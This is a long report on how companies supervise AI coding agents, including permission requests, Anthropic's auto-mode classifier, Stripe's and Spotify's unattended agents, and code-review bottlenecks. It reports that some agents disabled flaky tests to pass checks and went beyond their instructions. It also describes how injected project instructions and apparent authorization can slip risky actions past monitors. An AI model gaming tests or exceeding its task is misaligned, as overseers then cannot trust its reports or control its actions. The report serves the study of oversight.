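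Anthropic ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. A developer with 50 agents would reach 50 requests after one from each agent.

Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on most of its plans in August 2026, replaces these requests with an automatic check. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no approval. A second language model, used as a classifier, checks riskier actions such as shell commands or access to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. If it blocks an action, the agent tries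 a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

An agent receives an orchestrator's instruction as though the user had written it, so a task that no person requested can look authorized. The classifier therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, and reviews the agent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator.

In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. That is a very large difference, though the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Willison (2026) agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic checks are better than constant requests, but points out that 11% still got through and wants more independent confirmation. Willison gives the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to download a malicious package before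 running the tests, a step that looks like normal setup.

Anthropic's earlier evaluation used 52 dangerous actions that its agents had attempted in real sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In those cases, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For example, asking an agent to clean up a pull request doesn't authorize it to overwrite the branch's history. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

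Many developers had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode became the default. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In Anthropic's February figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The same figures, still Anthropic's latest on interruptions, show that experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

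Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who has to approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one. But a developer has to be watching an agent to interrupt it, and nobody can watch 50 at once. The higher interruption rate is therefore evidence about people watching a few sessions, and may not carry over to large fleets.

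### What developers keep for themselves

People pay more attention when the question is about what to build. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the decisions from transcripts.

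In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) studied supervision itself as work that developers can hand over. They watched 19 experienced developers use their usual agents on a task from their own projects, and asked them to diagram the process. From this they derived seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand and updating reusable material such as standing instructions. They had started from an older model of supervision, developed for autopilots and industrial robots, which had no separate stage for waiting.

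The researchers then used these stages to analyze developers' discussions on Reddit. Developers reduced the load by putting more effort into planning, passing some of the supervision to other agents, and turning advice they kept repeating into reusable instructions. Kiro's team relies mainly on planning, while OpenAI and Sumner used all three methods. So the teams running large fleets seem to use the same methods as individual developers, but with much more time and money.

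The same discussions also showed that developers still find it difficult to keep the agents' work in line with what they meant, insist on quality beyond a finished task, and understand what the agents have done. A reviewing agent can help with quality, but it's much less clear how it could help developers understand the code, because it removes one of their main reasons to read it.

Developers also want to stay involved. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 people for *Hedwig*, nearly all of them with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred the agent to consult them at key milestones, and two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the codebase (12). The sample is small, but the paper also cites a study of 48 people in which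 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end.

Their own coding agent, Hedwig, learns when to ask from a developer's past approvals and refusals. Some rules stay fixed, such as a ban on editing certain files. In a small test with simulated developers, Hedwig asked a cautious developer about all four changes that required it, plus two that didn't. Claude Code, with the same preferences in an instruction file, asked about only two of the four. The weakness of learning from approvals is that the agent would ask even fewer questions of developers who have stopped reading the requests they approve. In this test, Hedwig took an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer questions, and Claude Code users approve 97% of requests on average.

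### Selected successes and reports of strain

The accounts of large fleets come from people with a reason to publish them. AWS sells Kiro, OpenAI sells Codex, and Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its models before release. A team that tried 50 agents and gave up would be much less likely to write about it. The projects were also unusually well suited to agents. OpenAI's had no old code to work around, and Sumner's had a working program to copy and a huge test suite. An engineer maintaining a badly tested, 15-year-old billing system has none of these advantages. The Bun port is still good evidence that one person can direct dozens of agents on a suitable task, but none of these cases shows how often that works.

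Thoughtworks' *Macro trends in the tech industry* (2026) raises a related objection from consulting work. A single enthusiastic team can make almost anything work with agents, because its members sit together, review each other's work and know how much freedom to allow. Two hundred people cannot work that way, so they need shared conventions, a budget for computing, limits on what agents may access and someone responsible for the tools everyone depends on.

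Developers also describe the strain of running many agents. Groth quotes one, posting under the name Tibo, who runs up to ten on most days and jumps between conversations all day. Tibo estimates switching context perhaps 100 times as often as five years ago and says that "by the end of the day my brain is fried." Groth's orchestrators were meant to prevent this. In two weeks, the agents made more commits to one of Groth's apps than Groth had in five years, but Groth still reports being the bottleneck.

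## Unattended agents that end in a human review: Stripe and Spotify

Groth's orchestrators left fewer conversations to follow, but Groth still had to answer questions while the agents worked. At some companies, the agent works unattended from start to finish without asking anything, and a person reviews only the finished pull request. The payments company Stripe and the streaming service Spotify have both described such a system in detail.

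### One minion, from Slack message to pull request

Stripe calls its unattended coding agents minions. They work in a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines, which handles more than $1 trillion in payments a year. Much of the code depends on in-house libraries that language models don't know from training. Stripe's *Minions*, the first of two engineering posts from February 2026, therefore treats the job as harder than writing software from scratch.

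In Stripe's *Developer keynote* at the company's conference that April, Michelle Bu, who leads API design, started a minion on stage. A colleague had noticed that the documentation for a newly launched feature still carried a "public preview" badge, so Bu sent the agent a link to the page in Slack and asked it to remove the badge. *How Stripe's AI 'Minions' Ship 1,300 PRs Weekly from a Slack Emoji* (Vo, 2026) reports that engineers can also start a minion from a ticket, a document or an emoji reaction. When the pipeline detects a flaky test, it opens a ticket with a button that starts a minion to fix the test.

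A task like Bu's then goes through steps that Stripe has mostly fixed in advance. Before the model starts, ordinary code follows the links in the Slack thread that look relevant and collects what it finds. The run gets its own "devbox," the same kind of cloud machine that Stripe's engineers write code on. Stripe keeps a pool ready, so a devbox with a recent copy of the code is available within 10 seconds.

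The devbox has no access to real user data or production services, and it can't connect freely to the internet. Any damage the agent does should stay on that one machine, so Stripe lets it run commands without asking for permission, which avoids approval fatigue.

A program called a blueprint sets the order of the work. Some of its steps hand control to the model, while others run fixed code. For the badge, a step labeled "Implement task" would let the agent find the right file and edit it. Fixed steps would then run the linters and push the branch. The agent could do these things itself, but it would use more computing and might skip one. The agent also gets only a small selection of the nearly 500 tools on Stripe's internal tool server, because agents do better with fewer tools.

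The pushed branch goes to the CI system, which picks the relevant tests from more than three million. Some failing tests come with an automatic repair, which the system applies. The blueprint sends failures without one back to the agent for one more attempt. After the second push and test run, the branch goes to the engineer who asked for it, whether or not the tests pass.

Stripe set this limit because every round takes time and money, and each additional round helps less. The limit probably also makes the result easier to trust, because an agent with unlimited attempts has more chances to find a change that passes the tests without solving the problem.

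The engineer reads the finished change and can open the pull request, give the agent further instructions or finish the work by hand. A second engineer reviews the pull request once it is open. Two people have then looked at code that neither wrote, which would meet SLSA's two-person requirement. But if the first engineer only checks that the tests passed, just one person has reviewed the code.

Minions produced more than 1,000 merged pull requests a week when Stripe published the first post, and more than 1,300 by the second post ten days later. The April keynote again said "over 1,000," so 1,300 is still the latest exact figure. Agents wrote all the code in these pull requests. For comparison, Stripe averaged about 8,000 pull requests a week from all sources in 2024, according to eFinancialCareers' *Stripe's founder reveals how much its $344k software engineers are really producing*.

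Most of Stripe's AI-assisted code came from engineers using AI assistants, however. In March 2026 they created more than 57,000 pull requests this way, not counting those from minions. That is about 13,000 a week, or ten times the minions' output, although some may never have been merged. The two posts leave out how many minion runs failed and how many changes reviewers rejected.

### Why Spotify needed an agent

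Spotify had automated much of its maintenance before it used agents. Its Fleet Management system runs scripts that rewrite source code across thousands of software components, then opens a pull request in every repository that changes. Typical scripts raise a library's version number, update a configuration file or replace calls to an outdated function. The system has produced around half of Spotify's pull requests since mid-2024, according to the company's November 2025 post *1,500+ PRs Later*.

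The scripts worked well on uniform code. If every team calls a function the same way, a short script can replace all the calls. But one team may have wrapped the function in another function, and a second team may assemble its inputs in a different file, so the script needs a new rule for each exception. Spotify's script for the seemingly simple job of updating Java libraries grew to more than 20,000 lines. Only a few teams had the expertise and time to write anything more ambitious.

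According to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers, scripts had cut the time for a typical migration (moving all code to a new version of something) from nearly a year to under a week for 70% of the components. The other 30% had so many special cases that migrations stayed unfinished. This left both the old and new versions in the codebase, which presumably made the next script harder to write.

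In February 2025 Spotify began testing whether a language model could handle these cases. An engineer now describes the change in ordinary language, and an agent called Honk edits the code in place of the script. Fleet Management still chooses the repositories, opens the pull requests, gets them reviewed and merges them. Spotify later let employees give Honk individual tasks from Slack or GitHub. A separate agent talks to the employee to work out what they want, then writes the instructions for Honk.

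Teams had merged more than 1,500 of Honk's pull requests by November 2025. The total had passed 3,000 when Kelly-Fenton and Mitic announced their conference talk, *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time*. InfoQ reported that by the time of the talk in March 2026, the rate was 1,000 every ten days. This is about 700 a week, a little over half of Stripe's figure, but the two companies use their agents for different work, so the numbers are weak evidence of which system is better.

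### Automatic checks before a person sees the change

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three ways a run can fail. The agent may produce no pull request, which is a minor annoyance because someone can make the change by hand. It may produce a pull request that fails the pipeline's tests, leaving an engineer to decide whether the half-broken code is worth repairing. Or the change may pass every test and still be wrong. Spotify considers this the most serious failure because reviewers can easily miss one bad change when the same migration touches thousands of components.

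To catch problems early, Spotify gave the agent a set of automatic checks called verifiers. The system chooses them based on the repository's contents. For example, it activates the Maven verifier if it finds a configuration file for Maven, a build tool for Java. The system tells the agent only that it can request a check. The verifier runs the build tool and returns just the relevant errors, so the agent doesn't have to run each tool itself or search through pages of output. All the verifiers run again before the pull request opens, and a failure in any of them stops it from opening.

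These checks covered formatting, building and testing, but some agents went beyond their instructions by reorganizing unrelated code or disabling flaky tests. Disabling a test is especially bad here because it makes the pipeline more likely to pass while checking less.

Spotify therefore added a second language model as a judge, which checked whether the proposed change matched the original instructions after the other checks had run. Over thousands of sessions, it rejected about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected its work in about half of the rejected sessions.

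This saved people from reading a lot of unsuitable changes. But when Spotify published the figures in December 2025, it had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knew how many of its rejections were correct or how many bad changes it let through. The judge also checked the code against the instructions, so it could not catch a mistake in the instructions, such as an engineer telling Honk to use the wrong field.

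Spotify may no longer use the judge. Tech Trenches' *Honk Is Not Magic*, a critical essay from May 2026, says it was gone by March. The ordinary checks have become broader. In December they ran only on one type of Linux machine, which excluded the iPhone app. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that by June Honk could run builds on several operating systems.

### How the pipeline gets an ordinary pull request

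Stripe wrote its own blueprints and Spotify reused a system for running scripts, but their designs are very similar. In both, fixed code prepares the task, starts an isolated machine, runs the checks and pushes the result. The model works only between these steps. InfoQ's *Inkitt Builds a One-Shot PR Creator with Resumable Agent Orchestration* (2026) describes a third version, at the online fiction publisher Inkitt. An orchestrator records each task's progress, starts short-lived containers for the agents and limits retries. The result is a draft pull request that cannot merge until a person approves it.

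The agent's work ends in a commit, so the pipeline can treat it like any other commit. A minion stays outside the pipeline even when it tries to repair a failed test, because its repair is a new commit, which the pipeline tests from the beginning.

The isolated machine also prevents an agent from using some of the resources it finds. A minion can't install a package from a website its machine can't reach. Honk's container similarly has few programs and almost no access to surrounding systems. The code that pushes Honk's changes runs outside the agent, so the agent doesn't need the credentials to push them.

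Because of this isolation, Honk couldn't look up how a dataset was structured or read documentation elsewhere in the company during one large migration, so engineers had to put everything it needed into the instructions. Spotify later started giving the agent ways to gather its own context. That should shorten the instructions, but each new source of information also makes it harder to predict what a run will depend on.

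### Pull requests per reviewer

For these systems, the useful supervision ratio is the number of pull requests each person reviews in a given period, rather than the number of agents running. Stripe's engineers may have half a dozen devboxes at a time, some for their own work and some for minions. They could start 30 minions before lunch without having to follow any of them. A finished minion can wait, so the limit is how many changes the engineers and their colleagues can read.

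Neither company publishes this number. As a rough estimate, if the engineer who requested a change and the second reviewer each spend 15 minutes on it, 1,300 pull requests a week take 650 hours, or the full working time of about 16 people. That is manageable when spread over a large engineering department. One person spending 15 minutes per change can review only 20 pull requests in five hours, regardless of how many agents produced them.

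Individual output can be much higher. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), a first-person account from the company Imprint, describes how one person merged 170 pull requests in seven days. An internal cloud system for agents produced 153 of them. The other 17 were more delicate changes, written with an agent on a laptop. About 150 went to production. At 15 minutes each, reading all 170 would have taken more than 42 hours. A person with any other work that week would have to read faster, leave some of the reading to others, or rely on automatic checks.

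In Spotify's migrations, by contrast, one engineer writes the instructions, and the pull requests go to the many teams that own the affected code. Each team may have only one or two to review, although the engineer has started hundreds. Counting pull requests per requester would therefore overstate how much one person supervises, because many people share the reviewing. The disadvantage is that these reviewers didn't ask for the change and may know little about why it is necessary.

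Spotify also avoids many reviews altogether. By June 2026, Fleet Management had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes, the vast majority with no human involved. Its engineers were also opening pull requests 76% more often, mostly for code written with an agent. Spotify responds by merging safe changes automatically and saving human attention for the rest. That seems sensible for a routine version update, but somebody has to decide which changes count as safe, and at this scale a mistake in that decision affects many changes. Other companies have had similar trouble keeping up with reviews since agents arrived.

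### Tasks that suit unattended agents

Agents that cannot ask questions need tasks that raise few of them. Stripe's examples of such tasks include flaky tests, outdated feature switches and small problems that come up while an engineer is on call. Spotify's Honk moves code to newer language features, upgrades libraries whose new versions break old code, and edits configuration files. Spotify estimates that migrations like these take 60–90% less time than writing the code by hand.

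Part four of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, a case study published in April 2026, provides the best evidence on where the method stops working. A team had to replace two heavily used datasets. About 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data on a schedule) read directly from them. The pipelines used three frameworks, and the team planned to have Honk update all the pipelines within six months.

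One of the frameworks, Scio, gives developers a lot of freedom, and every team had used it differently. The instructions became so long and complicated that the team gave up on Scio and concentrated on the other two frameworks. For those, it first asked Claude to turn a migration guide for human engineers into instructions for Honk. This left gaps that a human reader of the guide could have asked a colleague about. Honk instead guessed which old field corresponded to which new one, and was often wrong.

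The team then wrote out every mapping in tables, and the results improved a lot. The team also listed fields that required a judgment about how a particular team used the data. Honk left those fields unchanged and added a comment linking to the guide, so the reviewer knew what was left to do. This is a good way to handle uncertainty when the agent can't ask questions during the run, but someone has to know beforehand which decisions will be difficult.

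Repositories in the two simpler frameworks rarely had automated tests that ran during the build, so Honk could not check its own changes. The automation therefore moved part of the work from writing code to testing it, because the teams that owned the code had to test each change by hand before merging it.

Spotify merged 240 pull requests in this migration and estimates that it saved 10 weeks of engineering time. That figure is probably too high, because 10 weeks was also the company's estimate for doing the entire migration manually, and the team dropped Scio, spent considerable time on the instructions and left the testing to others. The project still shows that an agent can make the same kind of change in hundreds of places once someone has described it precisely.

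Consistent code helps for the same reason. Most of Spotify's backend services use the same technology and a similar structure, so an agent has many good examples to copy. Agents perform measurably worse in the company's more fragmented codebases. Tech Trenches argues that Spotify's success therefore owes more to 15 years of standardization than to the agent. The argument lacks a comparison with an equally capable agent at a company without that preparation, but the abandoned Scio migration and Stripe's reliance on its existing machines and tests both support it.

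Tech Trenches also objects that Spotify's executives present Honk as evidence of faster product development even though it mainly performs migrations. Honk has taken on more varied requests since it became available in Slack, and product managers can use it to propose simple changes. But Spotify hasn't shown that an unattended agent can design a complicated new feature as reliably as it replaces an old library.

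### A change that passed every check

In September 2026 Spotify described the kind of failure it had feared most. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who heads technology and platforms at the company, reports that an automated dependency upgrade passed Spotify's checks that year but broke in production and affected users. Singer does not identify Honk as the cause, and the old scripts make such upgrades too. The weakness is the same in either case, because changes from both go through Fleet Management and can merge once they pass its checks.

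Spotify is strengthening those checks and also preparing for bad changes that still get through. It is expanding its capacity to roll changes back, and it now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the code, so the people who understand it are at work if something breaks. This restores some live supervision, but people now watch the running product instead of the agent.

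The need for such measures grows with the number of changes. Spotify's monthly merges have more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If the share of faulty changes stayed the same, the number of faults to find would also more than double. Spotify has not published the share of Honk's changes that it later had to undo, which would be a better measure of the system than the number merged. Spotify also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells Honk together with Fleetshift, the tool that runs these migrations.

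Singer blames the pace of change, which overtook the company's ways of measuring quality, and doesn't think AI-assisted code is inherently worse. In the mobile app, individual releases looked healthy while small regressions accumulated. A reviewer who sees one pull request at a time is unlikely to notice this buildup, however carefully they read.

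## Code review at 700 companies after coding agents arrived

The ParallelPilot experiment left out code review, and the accounts from Stripe and Spotify each cover one company with unusually good tooling. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 companies as they adopted coding agents. The companies wrote much more code but did not finish measurably more work, which Chen and Stratton attribute to a bottleneck in review.

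### Comparing companies that adopted at different times

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The August 2026 version of the paper uses about 300 million work events, including commits, pull requests, calendar entries and task tickets in Jira. The events cover more than 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*.

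Chen and Stratton used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at companies that adopted agents with the change over the same period at companies that hadn't adopted them yet. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the agents any growth that would have happened anyway. Suppose pull requests rise by 33% at a company that starts using agents in March, and by 10% over the same months at one that waits until October. The second company's growth is used to estimate what would have happened at the first without agents, so the estimated effect is 23 percentage points. Because companies adopted at different times, the researchers could make many such comparisons. They dated each adoption from direct measurements of AI use and from GitHub activity, and they separated agents from older coding assistants, which complete code that a person is mostly writing.

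The method assumes that nothing else affecting the results changed at the companies when they adopted agents. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-generated article about the paper, gives the example of companies that tighten their approval rules after an outage. Their reviews would take longer even if agents had no effect. By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, which left few for comparison in the last months. The results are therefore probably better evidence about earlier agents than about those of spring 2026.

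Jellyfish supplied the data but checked the manuscript only for proprietary information. A Stripe fellowship on the economics of AI provided part of the funding.

### More code, but no more finished work

The table shows the main results for agents, as UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarizes them.

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
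| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed tasks and larger features in Jira | No significant change |
| Average time from opening a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of pull requests where reviewers required changes | Nearly doubled |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Total employment | No significant change |

TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Time to merge includes automated tests, any time in a merge queue and the author's own corrections, so it is longer than the time reviewers spend on a change. A minority of pull requests left untouched for weeks can also raise the average.

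A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest increase in finished work. The researchers found no change in the size or complexity of Jira tasks, so companies don't seem to have packed more into each one. But some useful work never becomes a Jira task. In a comment on an early version of the paper, Jellyfish suggested that engineers may use the time they save to test more, review more thoroughly and repair old code. If so, more thorough reviews may explain part of the longer wait.

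Agents' code also appears to have needed more correction. Lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%, yet reviewers sent back nearly twice the share of them. Reviewers may have been stricter with code they knew came from an agent, but the simpler explanation is that the drafts were worse.

The 35% increase in comments is weaker evidence, because agents were writing 23.3% of all review comments by March 2026. If the increase includes those, 100 comments before would correspond to 135 now, of which people wrote about 104. People may therefore be writing hardly more comments per pull request than before, though this is only a rough check because the two figures don't cover exactly the same months.

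All these figures come from the August version, whose data end in March 2026. Agents have improved since then, and Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that the authors expect the bottleneck to shrink if better code needs less review. A November revision extends the data to August 2026, with 445 million events from 655 companies. Woodruff (2026) had argued days earlier that teams produce code faster than people can read it, and found in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the revision supports this. So the bottleneck probably lasted into the summer, though its size may have changed.

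A separate study of more than 500,000 developers on GitHub found a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, report that commits rose by 180% but software releases by only 30%. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula with this elasticity, if AI effort (A) and human effort (H) count equally, is:

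output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort both start at 1 and A rises to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Without more human effort, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the example shows how a large increase in code can lead to a small increase in finished software.

### Why a little more work causes a long wait

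It may seem odd that 23% more pull requests could make each one take 49% longer. A simple queue shows how this can happen. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 20 pull requests a day on average, and both the arrivals and the review times vary at random. The average time a pull request spends waiting and in review is then:

time in days = 1 / (20 − pull requests arriving per day)

When arrivals rise by 19%, from 16 to 19 a day, the time quadruples from 0.25 days to a full day, even though the reviewers can still handle more than arrives. These numbers are an illustration and don't come from the study.

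The delay grows so fast because a team needs spare capacity to recover from a busy day. Suppose a team can review 20 pull requests a day, and eight extra arrive one morning. If it normally gets 16 a day, it can clear the extra eight in two days. If it normally gets 19, it needs eight days, and another busy morning will probably come before then.

The queue also shows why the quality of the code matters. Start again with 16 arrivals and a capacity of 20. Raise the arrivals by 23% and, since more employees now review code, the capacity by 14%. The time rises from 0.25 to 0.32 days, which is only 28% longer. But if each review also takes 10% more work, it rises to about 0.95 days. A company that hires reviewers to deal with the volume can therefore lose most of the benefit if the code gets slightly harder to review. (The study counted people who review, not the hours they spend on it, so the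 real increase in capacity could be more or less than 14%.)

Reviewers don't work through a queue steadily. Pipeline Mag quotes a junior engineer, interviewed for the paper, whose project had only one senior engineer who could approve changes. The senior engineer looked at the junior's work about once a week. With a weekly review, a finished change waits half a week on average, however few changes there are, and if the reviewer sends it back, it waits until the following week. Doubling the share of rejected changes would cause long delays there even if the number of pull requests stayed the same.

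Longer waits also leave more pull requests open at once. The average number open equals the number opened per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. With the study's averages, a company that used to open 100 a day would go from about 700 open pull requests to almost 1,300. Authors have more unfinished changes to remember, and the main codebase has more time to change before each one merges. The fan-out formula leaves out these effects when a colleague does the reviewing, because it includes only the attention of the person running the agents.

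### Waiting times elsewhere

LinearB, which sells software for measuring and automating engineering work, published a 2026 benchmark based on more than 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. Agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as people's did. If reviewers took changes in order of arrival, both kinds would wait about equally long, so a gap this large suggests that reviewers put agents' changes off. They may find the code harder to judge, or nobody may be pressing them to review it. An engineer who has spent three days on a feature will usually chase a reviewer, but may forget one of a dozen changes that agents produced overnight.

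In public GitHub projects, by contrast, the median agent pull request merged faster than the median human one in every month that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) covers. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found shorter merge times for agents there, but the differences were small and were statistically significant only for GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

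This is partly because public projects review agents' changes less often than human ones. Among projects that merged some changes without review, *3100 Opinions* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes were unreviewed, compared with 8% to 14% of human changes. This looks like a deliberate choice based on risk, but tests are a strange thing to leave unreviewed, since the pipeline relies on them to check other changes. Companies more often require an approval for every change, so Chen and Stratton's data and LinearB's are probably better guides to company practice.

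LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More respondents said reviews had become slower (38%) than faster (25%). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Jellyfish and LinearB also sell products to companies worried about bottlenecks, so the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues is a useful check.

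Two-thirds of LeadDev's respondents said pull requests had grown, while Chen and Stratton's figures imply growth of only 6%. Both could be true, because the survey counted how many people had noticed growth, not how large it was. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, but 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. These answers are more worrying than the growth in pull requests, because they suggest that a human approval may provide less protection than the pipeline's record implies.

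### Agents as reviewers

Many people think other agents should do the reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents automatically verify every change so that developers don't have to wait for a colleague. Volunteer-run projects could benefit most, because they often lack people to review contributions. A common defense of human review is that it spreads knowledge through a team. The paper responds that an agent can write a fuller explanation than a busy senior engineer, which is true, but the explanation spreads knowledge only if colleagues read it.

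An agent can shorten the human review queue by finding faults before a person looks, so that fewer changes come back for a second review. It can also approve changes alone, which takes them out of the queue. Finding faults first saves less time, but a person still decides whether to approve each change.

By March 2026, 80% of the companies in Chen and Stratton's data used some form of AI review. It did not prevent the bottleneck, but people still wrote most of the review comments, so the data don't show what would happen if agents did most of the reviewing.

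Jellyfish tested the idea on 18 of its own engineers with an AI reviewer called Bugbot. The engineers more than doubled their pull requests, reviewers requested 39% fewer changes, and bugs per developer fell by 20%. But their pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of colleagues who didn't use the tool. Smaller changes contain fewer mistakes and are easier to review, so the tool may account for only part of the improvement. If the engineers' pull requests were as large as their colleagues' before the trial, twice as many at 18% of the size would contain only 36% as much code. Changes also took longer to merge, which Jellyfish attributes to the same human reviewers having more pull requests to review.

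The Bun port's reviewing agents and Spotify's judge caught faults, but these examples don't establish a reliable detection rate. Measuring a reviewer properly requires giving it code with known defects and counting how many it finds, as well as how often it objects to correct code. False alarms add to the human queue because people have to check them. In LeadDev's survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags.

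*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in public projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and found no surge of repairs in the 90 days after their code merged. But the odds that a project later reversed a change were half the baseline for the best agent and 31% above it for the worst. If the baseline reversal rate were 2%, the rate would be about 1% for the best agent and 2.6% for the worst. A team's choice of agent may therefore affect its review load more than its decision to use agents at all. The study doesn't show that reviewing the agents' code caused the good results, since people may also have given the agents easy tasks.

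### Shared blind spots

In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. The reviewer may then make the same mistakes as the author. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 defects and one reviewer finds 80. If a second reviewer also finds 80% of defects and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it would find 16 of the remaining 20. But if it uses the same model and misses defects for the same reasons, it might find only two or three. A team that only counts reviews would see two approvals either way and couldn't tell the difference.

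Neither LeadDev's survey nor Jellyfish's trial measures how large this overlap is for current agents. It probably depends on the kind of defect. A fresh session can easily catch an error check that the author left out by oversight. It is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of an ambiguous request if it reads the same request and interprets it the same way. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst whom Kerner interviewed, thinks AI can help with review but wouldn't let the agent that wrote the code do the final validation. Using a different model for review is a sensible precaution, though it may not remove the overlap entirely.

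A human reviewer can also misread a request, but may know things that aren't in the repository, such as why a customer needed a feature or what broke last time. This suggests saving human review for changes where that knowledge matters. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, would send changes to payments, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. Most of CodeRabbit's own low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review must have their changes reviewed by a person until their record improves.

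Teams can also limit the number of changes that reach reviewers. The programmer Armin Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust. In the example queue, cutting arrivals from 19 to 16 a day reduces the time a change takes from a day to six hours, without anyone reading faster. The drawback is that some useful changes never get reviewed. Ronacher doubts this can work forever if coding keeps getting faster. He suggests having machines review code as they write it, so that people see only what has passed the toughest automated review.

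Whichever approach a company chooses, it has to count the defects that reach users to know whether the approach works. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organizations do this, while 30% said their organizations track how much AI computing they use.

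## Ten times as many merges: Anthropic's new source control

Chen and Stratton found that human review held up the extra code from agents. At Anthropic, the tools that store, build and test code became a bottleneck too. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that merges rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day as of September. A team of seven took five months to move the company's main codebase from Git to Scion, an in-house system.

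The tenfold increase seems to compare an average with a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes the company's chart of daily merges, which reaches about 17,000 in early September and peaks at 30,401 on September 9. Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May average. Merges also fell below 1,000 a day during a "quiet week" at the end of July. If staff were away that week, the agents' output still depended heavily on people being there.

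### From Git to Scion

Git normally gives every copy of a repository the complete history, so each copy works offline. That suits most projects, but Anthropic keeps its code in one enormous repository. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* quotes figures of almost 100 GB for the history of the main branch and more than 25 GB for a compressed working copy. The CI system alone checks out the code about 25 million times a day. Fetching 25 GB each time would transfer more than 600 million GB a day. Several hundred internal mirrors of the repository handled the load for a while, but they became harder to operate as merges increased.

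Nearly all the machines requesting code belonged to agents and automated jobs that were always online, so they gained little from Git's ability to work offline. Scion therefore keeps the history on central servers and sends each machine only the files it reads. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, a Japanese summary of Anthropic's post, explains the design. A Git commit points to a snapshot of all the files, whereas a Scion "changeset" lists only the files that changed and where to find their new contents. The work of merging therefore depends on the size of the change, not the size of the repository, and servers can accept changesets without locking the repository or coordinating with each other.

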